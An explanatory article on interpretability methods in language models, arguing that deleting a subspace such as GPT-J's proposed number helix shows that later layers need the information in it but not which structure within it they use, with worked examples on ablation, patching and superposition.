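# Why removing a concept's subspace from a neural network does not isolate a mechanism

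## Subspaces, ablation and patching in a language model

Subspace ablation is a technique in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher deletes whatever a language model's internal state holds in a few chosen dimensions, then lets the model continue running. If the model then fails at some skill, such as adding two numbers, the researcher concludes that the skill depended on those dimensions. Some researchers who had already found an orderly arrangement in those dimensions, such as a helix along which the model lays out numbers, also conclude that the model uses the arrangement to perform the skill, which is much harder to justify.

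### The residual stream

Text enters a transformer, the usual design for a language model, as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, and its layers change that vector one after another. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step from one layer to the next as

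h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the vector that reaches layer ℓ and F_ℓ(h_ℓ) is the layer's output. (Where the layer contains attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, F also depends on the vectors of other tokens.) The layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. At any depth, then, the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model turns it into a score for every possible next token.

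The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers read from it through linear maps (weighted sums of its entries) and write back through linear maps too, so the individual entries have no special status. If we rotated the whole stream and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly the same. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which may mix all the entries, rather than in single entries.

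The stream also has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, the elementary computing units that write to it. A typical layer has four neurons for every dimension of the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons of 25 layers have written to the stream, or 100 neurons for every dimension. At least some pieces of information therefore probably share dimensions.

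### Directions, subspaces and projections

A direction is a vector u of length one. The number uᵀh, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far the state h extends along u. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions, so one direction gives a line and two give a plane. If the directions are at right angles to one another, they form an orthonormal basis of the subspace, and we can make them the columns of a matrix U. Then Uᵀh lists the coordinates of h within the subspace, and UUᵀh is the projection of h, the point in the subspace closest to h. The remainder, h − UUᵀh, is at right angles to the subspace.

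Suppose the stream had only three dimensions, with h = (2, 5, 5), and the plane has basis u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The coordinates of h in the plane are 2 and 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The projection is 2u₁ + 7u₂ = (2, 4.2, 5.6), and the remainder is (0, 0.8, −0.6). Because u₂ mixes the second and third entries, setting entries of h to zero cannot remove the projection and leave the remainder unchanged.

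### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation of a subspace keeps the remainder and throws the projection away:

h − UUᵀh

In the example, this leaves (0, 0.8, −0.6). Any other state would also end up with coordinates 0 and 0 in the plane, whatever its original coordinates there.

The trouble is that zero is a value like any other, and perhaps one the later layers never meet in normal running. Belrose and colleagues describe how this misleads. Imagine a direction along which every state has roughly the same large coordinate. It encodes nothing about the input, but later computation may rely on it as a constant offset. Setting it to zero does great damage, and the direction then looks as if it held important information. Their remedy is mean ablation, which substitutes the projection of the average state h̄ over some dataset:

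h − UUᵀh + UUᵀh̄

With h̄ = (1, 6, 3), whose coordinates in the plane are 1 and 6, the example state becomes (1, 4.4, 4.2). Resample ablation substitutes the projection of a state h′ that the model produced on another input, drawn at random:

h − UUᵀh + UUᵀh′

With h′ = (4, 0, 5), whose coordinates are 4 and 4, the result is (4, 3.2, 2.6).

Mean and resample ablation stay closer to states the model really produces, but they delete less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that both remove only the information that varies across the dataset. If the dataset consists entirely of sums, a mean-ablated state can still encode that the text is a sum. Resampling also replaces the right information with wrong information, so a model that adds with a resampled number may fail by correctly answering a different sum.

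*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which removed attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) rather than subspaces, used zero ablation because the mean-ablation variants it tried barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal. That caution seems right, because an ablation result always depends on the values the experimenter substitutes for the removed activations.

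### Activation patching

Ablation measures the effect of removing part of a model's state, while activation patching, also known as interchange intervention, measures the effect of replacing that part with its value from a different, chosen input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* An experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the state at some layer, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the state at that layer with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the overwritten state matters for recalling where the landmark is.

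The choice of the two prompts determines what a patching experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a state at the Colosseum prompt encodes many things at once, including that the text is English and that it states a fact about a location. Ablation disturbs all of them. A patch from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, whereas a patch from an Italian version of the sentence would locate where the model stores the language.

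To patch a subspace, one swaps only the projection. With a base state h_b, from the run under modification, and a source state h_s, from the stored run, the patched state is

h_b + UUᵀ(h_s − h_b)

For a single direction u, this reduces to h_b + (uᵀh_s − uᵀh_b)u. The arithmetic is the same as in resample ablation, so the base (2, 5, 5) and the source (4, 0, 5) again give (4, 3.2, 2.6). The experimental design differs because, in patching, the experimenter knows how the two inputs differ and can predict the new output. Even a correct prediction can overstate the role of the subspace.

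Patching a subspace requires finding one first. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds one by training. The researcher writes a causal model, a small program with named intermediate variables. DAS then adjusts a rotation of the network's state, keeping the network itself frozen, until patching a few of the rotated dimensions changes the output as the program predicts. Its score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches on which the network's output matches the program's prediction.

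### Necessity and sufficiency

A part of the state is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if supplying that part is enough to produce the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda connect each property to a direction of patching between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run ("noising") tests which parts are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests which parts are sufficient to restore it.

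Corrupting a component can break a behaviour that restoring it alone would not recover, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a component C fires only if both A and B do. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but restoring A alone has no effect while B is still corrupted. Now suppose C fires if either A or B does. Restoring either is enough, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still activates C. Real models contain arrangements of this second kind. Some attention heads are normally idle and take over when another head fails, and in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up about 70 percent of the lost contribution. A harmless ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use what was removed.

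Sufficiency also comes in a weak and a strong form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a sufficient component as one that produces the behaviour when only that component is active, but the test it prescribes is denoising, which leaves the rest of the network running. A much harder test is to keep a set of components and replace everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) applied this test to components that had looked necessary for a model's predictions. The predictions survived in 33 percent of cases when everything else was replaced with zeros, and in 3 percent when it was replaced with resampled values. The necessity score for the same components stayed between 74 and 81 percent whichever replacement was used.

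A component that is sufficient in the weak form may not be the only one that is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes that researchers often describe a set of components as "the" mechanism after a patch has changed the output, when other pathways might have changed it equally well. It recommends running both noising and denoising, which helps test whether the components are necessary but does not settle whether others would also be sufficient.

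### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers call the properties that a network represents its features, but they have no agreed definition of the word. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human could understand, and any property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network. They tentatively favour the last. If representations are linear, as is commonly assumed, each feature has its own direction, and the state is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active.

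A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions. This works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, but it causes interference, because each active feature looks like a slight activation of others. In one of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, five sparse features shared two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

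Under superposition, ablating one feature also weakens the features that overlap with it. In the pentagon, each feature's direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. Deleting one direction reduces the reading of each neighbour from 1 to about 0.90, and the reading of each farther feature from 1 to about 0.35. Two dimensions are an extreme case. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, the overlap between any two features can be tiny, but each feature has many more features to overlap with.

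A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network trained to separate such features. Its encoder turns a state h into a much longer list z, whose entries are nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state as W_dec z plus a constant. Training minimises the rebuilding error and, in the version that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, also penalises nonzero entries in z. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's state space, which researchers treat as a candidate feature.

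### Four claims about a subspace

A finding about a subspace can amount to any of four claims:

1. The subspace carries information about some variable.
2. The model uses that information.
3. A named structure in the subspace, such as a line, a circle or a helix, is what the model uses.
4. A named algorithm operates on that structure.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it and needs its own evidence, which papers do not always supply. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. They repeatedly found measurements such as ablation effects offered as causal evidence without the assumptions needed to justify that use.

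If a variable can be predicted from states projected onto a subspace, the subspace carries information about that variable, but the model may not use it. Makelov and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a direction along which the states for two prompts differ but which every later weight matrix multiplies to zero. The prompts can be told apart along that direction, but it has no effect on what the model does.

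Evidence that a model uses a concept has to come from an intervention, and ablation can provide it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to a brain region reveals that the region was involved in some behaviour. They state that ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses a concept, but do not characterise how the model uses it.

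A subspace can get a perfect patching score and still be mislabeled. In the work that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues studied a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. They found a 256-dimensional subspace that behaved exactly like a yes-or-no variable for whether one word entails the other (as "dog" entails "mammal"), with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace to find the identity of one of the words, and it reached 98 percent. The subspace therefore encoded the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check scored about 50 percent, no better than chance, on a different network trained to compare pairs of objects for equality, so that network does seem to store the relation itself.

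Several algorithms can produce the same behaviour. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, to say yes only if a price fell between two bounds. They wrote four programs that would always answer correctly, so correct answers alone could not show which one the model used. One program checks the price against the lower bound first and leaves the rest to the final step, another checks each bound separately, a third measures the price's distance from the midpoint, and a fourth passes the whole interval along as a single variable. When Wu and colleagues trained subspaces to match each program's intermediate variables, the two programs with boundary checks scored at or above the model's own accuracy on the task, 85 percent. The other two peaked at about 72 percent, compared with about 60 percent for a random rotation.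 Patching therefore narrowed the four candidates to two, which differ only in how much of the boundary checking they make explicit.

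## The number helix and the experiment that removed it

Whether a model uses a named structure is easiest to examine when someone has written the structure down exactly, as Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did for numbers. They studied three language models with six to eight billion parameters, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and concluded that all three store a number as a point on a helix and use the helix to add. (They also proposed that the models turn the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum, by a "Clock" algorithm that needs evidence of its own.)

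The models completed prompts of the form a+b=, with a and b between 0 and 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent of the 10,000 combinations correctly, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent. All three models encode each of these numbers as a single token, so the residual stream at that token is the obvious place to look for its representation. Most of the detailed work is on GPT-J, whose feed-forward layers (MLPs) have the simpler design.

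### Periods and a line

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the integers from 0 to 359 and stored the residual stream after the first layer in a table, with one row per number and one column per dimension of the stream. A Fourier transform rewrites each column as a sum of waves, and the size of a wave measures how strongly the column repeats at that wave's period. They averaged over the columns and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. These periods are unsurprising in decimal notation, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers and parity every two.

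The peak at period 2 appears with 360 numbers but not with 361, because the Fourier transform of an odd number of samples has no wave with a period of exactly 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge this limitation but defend period 2 because it affects the model's answers in their later tests.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found the same three periods in the number embeddings of many models. They also ran an early subspace ablation on a version of GPT-2-XL that they had fine-tuned on addition. They filtered out either the components with periods longer than about ten or those with shorter periods. Removing the long-period components from the attention layers, or the short-period ones from the MLP layers, did not hurt the model's accuracy. They inferred that the MLP layers mainly approximate the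 size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly determine remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even.

Fourier peaks alone are poor evidence that a model has a usable representation. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found these peaks in every pretrained system it examined, including word embeddings that predate transformers, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in training text. The paper then compared a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, trained on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger period-10 signal, but a linear classifier trying to read the last digit from its embeddings did no better than chance. The same kind of classifier scored 85 on the transformer, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

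This happens because a peak at period 10 depends on averages. The average embedding of the numbers ending in 3 must differ from the average of those ending in 4, and so on, but the numbers within each group can scatter by any amount. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with numbers placed along a line at position Ar + Bm, where r is the last digit and m counts the tens. The constant A sets the height of the peak. When B is small, numbers with the same last digit sit close together. When B is large, the groups interleave and no linear classifier can separate them, although the peak is just as high.

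The representations also have a component that grows with the number. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of states varies most. For the numbers 0 to 99, the position along the first of these directions is nearly linear in a. Over a longer range, the line breaks sharply at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently, so Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers with at most two digits. In the accompanying blog post, also called *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni gives another reason to expect such a component: it is hard to see how a model could tell which of two numbers is greater from periodic features alone.

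### The helix as a formula

The proposed representation combines the line with four circles. If h is the state at the token for the number a, then

h = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine numbers that depends only on a. C is a matrix whose nine columns are vectors in the residual stream, which has 4,096 dimensions in GPT-J. Each column is the direction in which the state moves when the matching entry of B(a) changes. With only one circle, the formula would describe an ordinary helix, because the cosine and sine trace a circle while the linear term increases. Kantamneni and Tegmark use four circles, which turn at different speeds and share one linear term, and call the result a generalised helix.

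For a = 23, rounding to two places, B(a) is [23, −1, 0, −0.81, −0.59, −0.31, 0.95, 0.13, 0.99]. For a = 33, the six entries for periods 2, 5 and 10 are the same, because both numbers end in 3. Only the linear entry and the two entries for period 100 differ. The period-2 sine is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine functions help distinguish one whole number from another.

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose period 100 partly because its wave was large and partly because they expected a base-10 system to use it. They did not rely on the wave's size alone because they distrusted the long periods in their Fourier analysis.

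To find C, they took the states at the token for a in the addition prompts, reduced them to 100 principal components, fitted the nine functions by linear regression, and mapped the result back into the full residual stream. They repeated this at every layer. In these models, a token's state depends only on the text up to that token, so b, which comes later, cannot affect the state at a. The regression therefore has only 100 distinct states to fit, one for each value of a, and reducing them to 100 components should lose nothing.

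They also checked that the curve is continuous. They fitted a helix with period 100 to the numbers that do not end in 3, then projected the states for 3, 13 and so on up to 93 into the fitted space. Each landed roughly at its expected position on the curve. For example, 93 landed between 89 and 95.

### Putting the fitted curve in place of the state

To test whether GPT-J uses the curve, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a corrupted prompt a′+b and overwrote the state at the token for a′ with C·B(a), the point on the fitted curve for a different number a. They measured how much this raised the logit (the model's raw score) of the answer a + b. They averaged the result over 100 pairs of prompts at each layer, using only prompts that the model answers correctly.

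Four other patches provide a comparison. The first inserts the real state for a, which measures how much there is to recover. The second inserts only the first nine principal components of that state. The third inserts a fit that uses the circles without the linear term, and the fourth inserts a polynomial fit in a with powers from 1 to 9. The table gives the rise in the logit at each patch's best layer, for addition and five other tasks on GPT-J.

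| Task | Polynomial | Circles only | Helix | Nine principal components | Real state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 3.09 | 6.83 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 2.93 | 6.52 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 4.84 | 4.85 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 7.86 |
| a modulo 2 (odd or even) | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 2.98 | 4.34 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 6.70 |

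On addition, the helix at its best layer recovers 86 percent of the effect of the real state at its best layer, which may be a different one. The helix also beats the nine principal components, even though they preserve the real positions of the numbers along the nine directions where the states vary most. It fits less of the variation but keeps more of the information needed for addition. The polynomial has as many terms as the helix, but a curve of degree nine turns at most eight times, so it cannot follow the last digit, which runs from 0 to 9 ten times between 0 and 99.

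Fitting nine functions to only 100 states leaves some room for overfitting, so Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the curve to 80 percent of the numbers and patched with the other 20 percent. The helix and the circles still beat PCA on the held-out numbers. In another control, they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the state for 23 might carry the label 71. The shuffled helix had no causal effect. This is expected if the order of the numbers matters, because eight working functions fitted to 100 shuffled states should account for only about 8 percent of their variance.

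The fits also worked at the token for b, and in Pythia and Llama. In Pythia, the best helix with one circle used period 100. The best with two circles added period 10, and the best with three added period 5, so period 2 came last.

These patches test the form of the representation. The inserted state is only a point on the curve, so it lacks whatever the real state for *a* contains off the curve. If addition depended heavily on some property that the nine functions cannot express, the patch would do badly, as the polynomial does. However, the evidence is much stronger for circles than for a helix. Dropping the linear term, which turns the helix into a set of circles, lowers the score only from 7.21 to 6.83. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this small gap to mean that the model adds mainly with the periodic features.

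Later work supports the periodic features, but the helix's exact shape is less settled. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers made of sine waves to read numbers from the internal states of six models. In most of their tests, the classifiers were more than 90 percent accurate on numbers absent from the training set. The list of periods may be incomplete, since Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, recovered periods 20 and 50, along with 2, 5, 10 and 100, from Llama's state at the last token of an addition prompt.

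*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several candidate shapes in the same three models, at the "=" token rather than the number token. The comparisons covered addition and multiplication, and quantities such as digits and carries as well as whole numbers. The evidence favoured a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the value, in 1,208 of 1,457 comparisons. It favoured a torus, built from two circles, in 230, and a helix with a constant radius and a single period in two. Kumar and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the helix account, since the ribbon includes the constant-radius, single-period helix as a special case. They did not test the helix with four circles, so the result does not show that a ribbon would fit better than that helix.

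### What the helix leaves out

The helix does worse than the nine principal components on three of the six tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. The gap is largest for multiplication, 5.16 against 6.65. Some of that gap may come from the smaller set of numbers in the task, because when every a is even, the period-2 cosine is constant and the helix has only seven functions that vary, against nine components for PCA. This explanation does not apply to division, where the helix only ties with the polynomial.

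Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that there is "potentially additional structure in numerical representations" that the helix does not capture. They suggest that the models may use this structure for tasks other than addition.

The GPT-J prompts for addition, subtraction, division, multiplication and parity all begin with "Output ONLY a number.", followed by the number a. The model's state at a depends only on the text up to that point, so for a given a it is identical in all five tasks. Anything in that state that helps with division or multiplication is therefore also present when the model adds, whether or not addition uses it.

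### Deleting the helix dimensions

Kantamneni and Tegmark nevertheless say they are confident that the model uses the helix for addition. To support this, they removed the helix dimensions from GPT-J's residual stream at the token for *a*, which hurt addition about as much as removing the entire state at that layer. They read the result as additional causal evidence "that the helix is necessary for addition".

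They describe the operation as ablating C†, the pseudo-inverse of C, from the state. For any state h, C†h is the list of nine weights that brings a weighted sum of C's columns as close as possible to h. Multiplying those weights by C gives the projection of h onto the span of the columns. They do not write out the ablation itself, but the natural reading is

h − CC†h

which is zero ablation of that span. Because the period-2 sine contributes nothing, the span has in effect eight dimensions. The operation leaves the other 4,088 dimensions of the stream as they were.

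The columns of C are mostly at right angles to one another, as one would hope if each described a separate component of the helix. However, the columns for the linear term and the period-100 sine overlap in direction. Their functions, a and sin(2πa/100), have a correlation of −0.78 between 0 and 99, because the sine is mostly positive for the lower numbers and mostly negative for the higher ones. This correlation makes it hard for a regression to separate their contributions. The regression can strengthen both columns along the same direction while changing the fitted curve relatively little, so some of the overlap may come from the fitting rather than from the model. The span of the two columns together is therefore more reliable than either column alone.

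The overlap affects the ablation in two ways. First, if an experimenter subtracted the projection onto each column separately, they would subtract the two columns' shared part twice. Projecting onto the whole span, as CC† does, avoids this.

Careful arithmetic does not remove the other effect. As with the overlapping features in the pentagon, deleting the linear direction also weakens the reading of the period-100 sine. Because the ablation removes both components, it cannot show whether addition needs the linear component, the period-100 circle or both. These are the only parts of the helix that distinguish 23 from 33, so the ambiguity affects the information about tens.

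The size of the damage from the ablation is still good evidence that later computation depends on something in the eight deleted dimensions. The patch could not show this, because it could succeed even if the real state also held the number in other dimensions that the model could use equally well for addition. If the state did hold the number elsewhere in this way, deleting eight dimensions out of 4,096 should have done little damage.

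The ablation is not evidence about the form of what it removes. The patch inserts C·B(a), so its success depends on the nine functions that make the curve a helix. The ablation formula does not contain B(a), and it depends on C only through the span of its columns. It would delete exactly the same dimensions if the same 100 numbers lay in that span along a different curve, or in no orderly arrangement.

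## Why removal cannot tell which structure mattered

Getting from the ablation of the helix's dimensions to the conclusion that GPT-J needs the helix takes an argument, which is short enough to write out:

1. The subspace contains the helix.
2. Removing the subspace destroys the model's ability to add.
3. Therefore the model needs the helix in order to add.

Statements 1 and 2 can both be true while statement 3 is false. Deleting the subspace removes the helix along with everything else the state held in those dimensions, and the model may have needed only the rest. The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that the subspace is dedicated, meaning that it carries the helix and nothing else the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark do not argue for this premise.

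Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for one of their own ablations in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters have passed since the last line break, and it represents these counts along a curve. Six dimensions hold 95 percent of the variance among its average states for counts from 1 to 150. Zero-ablating the leading dimensions in one early layer did serious damage only where the next token was a line break.

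They warn in a footnote against generally assuming that such a subspace is dedicated to one concept, since other features may share it in superposition. They consider the ablation better justified in their case because the subspace is "densely active". Every token has a character count, so the count would interfere with a second feature stored in these dimensions at nearly every token.

That is a reasonable defence against features unrelated to the character count. It does not rule out other quantities that depend on the count, such as whether the line is more than half full, because they would be present whenever the count is. The argument is also harder to make for the helix, since most tokens in ordinary text are not numbers.

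### Different structures, same deletion

Suppose two models store numbers in the same subspace but arrange them differently. Let P be the projection onto the subspace, C a matrix whose columns span it, and r(a) the part of the state at right angles to it. One model has the state C·f(a) + r(a) at the token for a, and the other has C·g(a) + r(a), where f and g are any two lists of functions. Since PC = C, zero ablation gives

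(I − P)(C·f(a) + r(a)) = r(a)

(I − P)(C·g(a) + r(a)) = r(a)

where I is the identity matrix. The two models end up with exactly the same state for every number. Here f could be the functions that make up the helix, and g could place the numbers at random. The effect on the output may differ, because the models may have different later layers, but neither f nor g affects what the deletion leaves.

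In two dimensions, model A might place each number a on a circle at (cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10)). Model B might use one coordinate for parity (1 for even, −1 for odd) and the other for size (1 for numbers of 50 or more, −1 for the rest). The number 23 is at (−0.31, 0.95) in model A and at (−1, −1) in model B. A's numbers form a ring of ten points, and B's occupy the four corners of a square. Zero ablation moves every number in both models to (0, 0). If both models then fail at addition, a researcher who has plotted only model A may conclude that the circle was necessary, even though model B failed the same test without one.

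*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* also points out that the projection of a state onto a subspace is the same whichever basis describes the subspace, so evidence about the subspace cannot establish what individual directions within it mean. Singling out one basis requires a further constraint, such as sparsity or statistical independence. The paper uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. It gives the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, all the structures that could occupy a given span form an equivalence class under ablation, and distinguishing them requires a different kind of intervention.

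In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues express an ablation study as a causal model with only an input, an output and one two-valued variable aligned with the ablated part. That variable can represent whether the part is intact, but not a structure within it, such as a curve.

### Parity, the units digit and size

The helix shares its subspace with other useful quantities, and for the numbers 0 to 99 we can calculate how much of each it contains. Three examples are whether a is odd or even, its units digit, and whether it is 50 or more. All three would help a model add. The parities of two numbers determine the parity of their sum, their units digits determine the sum's units digit, and if both numbers are 50 or more, the sum has three digits.

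Parity is the simplest case. The period-2 cosine, cos(πa), is 1 when a is even and −1 when a is odd, so (1 − cos(πa))/2 is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones.

The units digit r takes each value from 0 to 9 equally often, so its variance is 8.25. Because it repeats every ten numbers, it is the sum of a constant and waves that complete k = 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 cycles in ten numbers. These waves have periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. The Fourier coefficient for each is

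c_k = (1/10) Σ r·e^(−2πikr/10) = 1/(e^(−2πik/10) − 1)

where the sum runs over r = 0 to 9, and its size is

|c_k| = 1/(2 sin(πk/10))

The coefficients for k and 10 − k describe the same wave, so each wave contributes 2|c_k|² to the variance. The exception is k = 5, which has no separate partner and contributes |c_5|². From k = 1 to k = 5, the contributions are 5.236, 1.447, 0.764, 0.553 and 0.250, for a total of 8.25. The helix includes the waves with periods 10, 5 and 2, which contribute 6.933, or 84 percent of the variance.

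The flag for "50 or more" is 0 for half the numbers and 1 for the other half, so its variance is 0.25. For the wave that completes one cycle in 100 numbers, the same method gives |c_1| = 1/(100 sin(π/100)), or about 0.318. This wave contributes 2|c_1|² = 0.203 to the variance, so the period-100 circle captures 81 percent of it.

The table shows the share of each property's variance that a weighted sum of the helix's functions can capture. The last column also includes the linear term, which matters mainly for the flag.

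| Property of a | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Whole helix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Units digit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 63.5% | 0% | 84.1% |
| 50 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81.1% | 88.1% |

These figures are for linear readers, and a later layer can do better because its neurons are nonlinear. The best linear estimate of the flag from the period-100 circle is about 0.5 − 0.64 sin(2π(a + 0.5)/100), which is below 0.5 for every number from 0 to 49 and above it for every number from 50 to 99. A neuron that switches on at 0.5 would therefore classify all 100 numbers correctly. The ten units digits also occupy ten different points on the period-10 circle, so a nonlinear reader could identify each of them.

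Deleting the helix's dimensions largely removes all three properties, at least for linear readers. Least-squares regression chooses C so that the unexplained part of the state is uncorrelated with the helix's functions. Projecting out the columns of C therefore leaves nothing that correlates with those functions across the 100 numbers. A linear reader could then recover none of the parity, at most 16 percent of the variance of the units digit, and at most 12 percent of the variance of the flag. The damage to addition could come from losing any or all of the three.

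Parity is one of the helix's own terms, so a model that needs parity does need part of the helix. But this supports only a claim about what information the model needs. A model could read parity, an approximate units digit and an approximate size from these dimensions as three separate quantities, without ever treating a number as a position on a curve. Deleting those dimensions would harm this model too. Patching in the fitted curve would not rule out such a model either, because inserting C·B(a) also inserts every weighted sum of the functions in B(a). The patch shows that these functions carry most of what addition needs, but not how later layers combine them.

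The Fourier analysis also suggests that GPT-J does not store the units digit along a straight line in the residual stream. If it did, waves with periods 10/3 and 2.5 would appear in the spectrum, and both would be slightly stronger than the period-2 wave. But Kantamneni and Tegmark report peaks only at periods 2, 5 and 10.

The calculation shows what a model could read from the subspace, but not whether GPT-J reads it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an experiment that removed 23 directions from the internal state of a network performing a parity task. A linear classifier trained after the removal scored 0.514 at detecting parity, where guessing would score 0.5. Parity had been easy to read from those directions, but the network performed the task just as well without them.

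### Other features, size and constant offsets

A subspace can also hold features of other variables through superposition. The state at the token for *a*, for example, may carry a trace of the prompt's opening instruction to output only a number. If the direction of that trace partly overlapped the helix's subspace, deleting the helix would weaken the trace, and the model might produce something other than a number. Performance on addition would then fall for a reason unrelated to the calculation. This kind of failure is realistic, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found that some of GPT-J's wrong answers are not numbers even without ablation.

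Such features are hard to notice in the helix experiment. The opening instruction never changes, so the 100 states differ only because *a* differs. Features of other variables add the same vector to every state, so a plot of how the states differ would not show them.

Even a single feature can carry one kind of information in its angle and another in its size. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week around a circle. The states vary most along another direction, which they call "intensity" and which appears as the circle's radius, so the whole arrangement is closer to a cone. The angle identifies the day, as their interventions on Mistral 7B also suggest. The radius may measure how strongly a state represents a weekday at all.

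Gurnee and colleagues similarly take the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate of the character count, and the length of the projection as its confidence in that estimate. Zero-ablating the subspace removes both. If the model then stops breaking lines correctly, it may have lost the count or the signal that the count is reliable.

The constant offsets that led Belrose and colleagues to prefer mean ablation may have the largest effect of all. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme example. In LLaMA2-7B, a few entries of the residual stream are enormous. The two largest average about 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. These large entries always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and they vary between inputs by only about 6 percent of their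 average size.

Sun and colleagues set these entries to a fixed value at the layer where they first appear, then measured the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Zeroing the massive entries reduced both models to about the level of guessing, while zeroing the same number of median-sized entries caused no drop. Replacing the massive entries with their means removed all their variation and did almost no harm, so the models need the values themselves and not any information about the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) explains that attention layers draw nearly the same contribution at every position from the tokens with massive activations, so these tokens supply a constant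 term.

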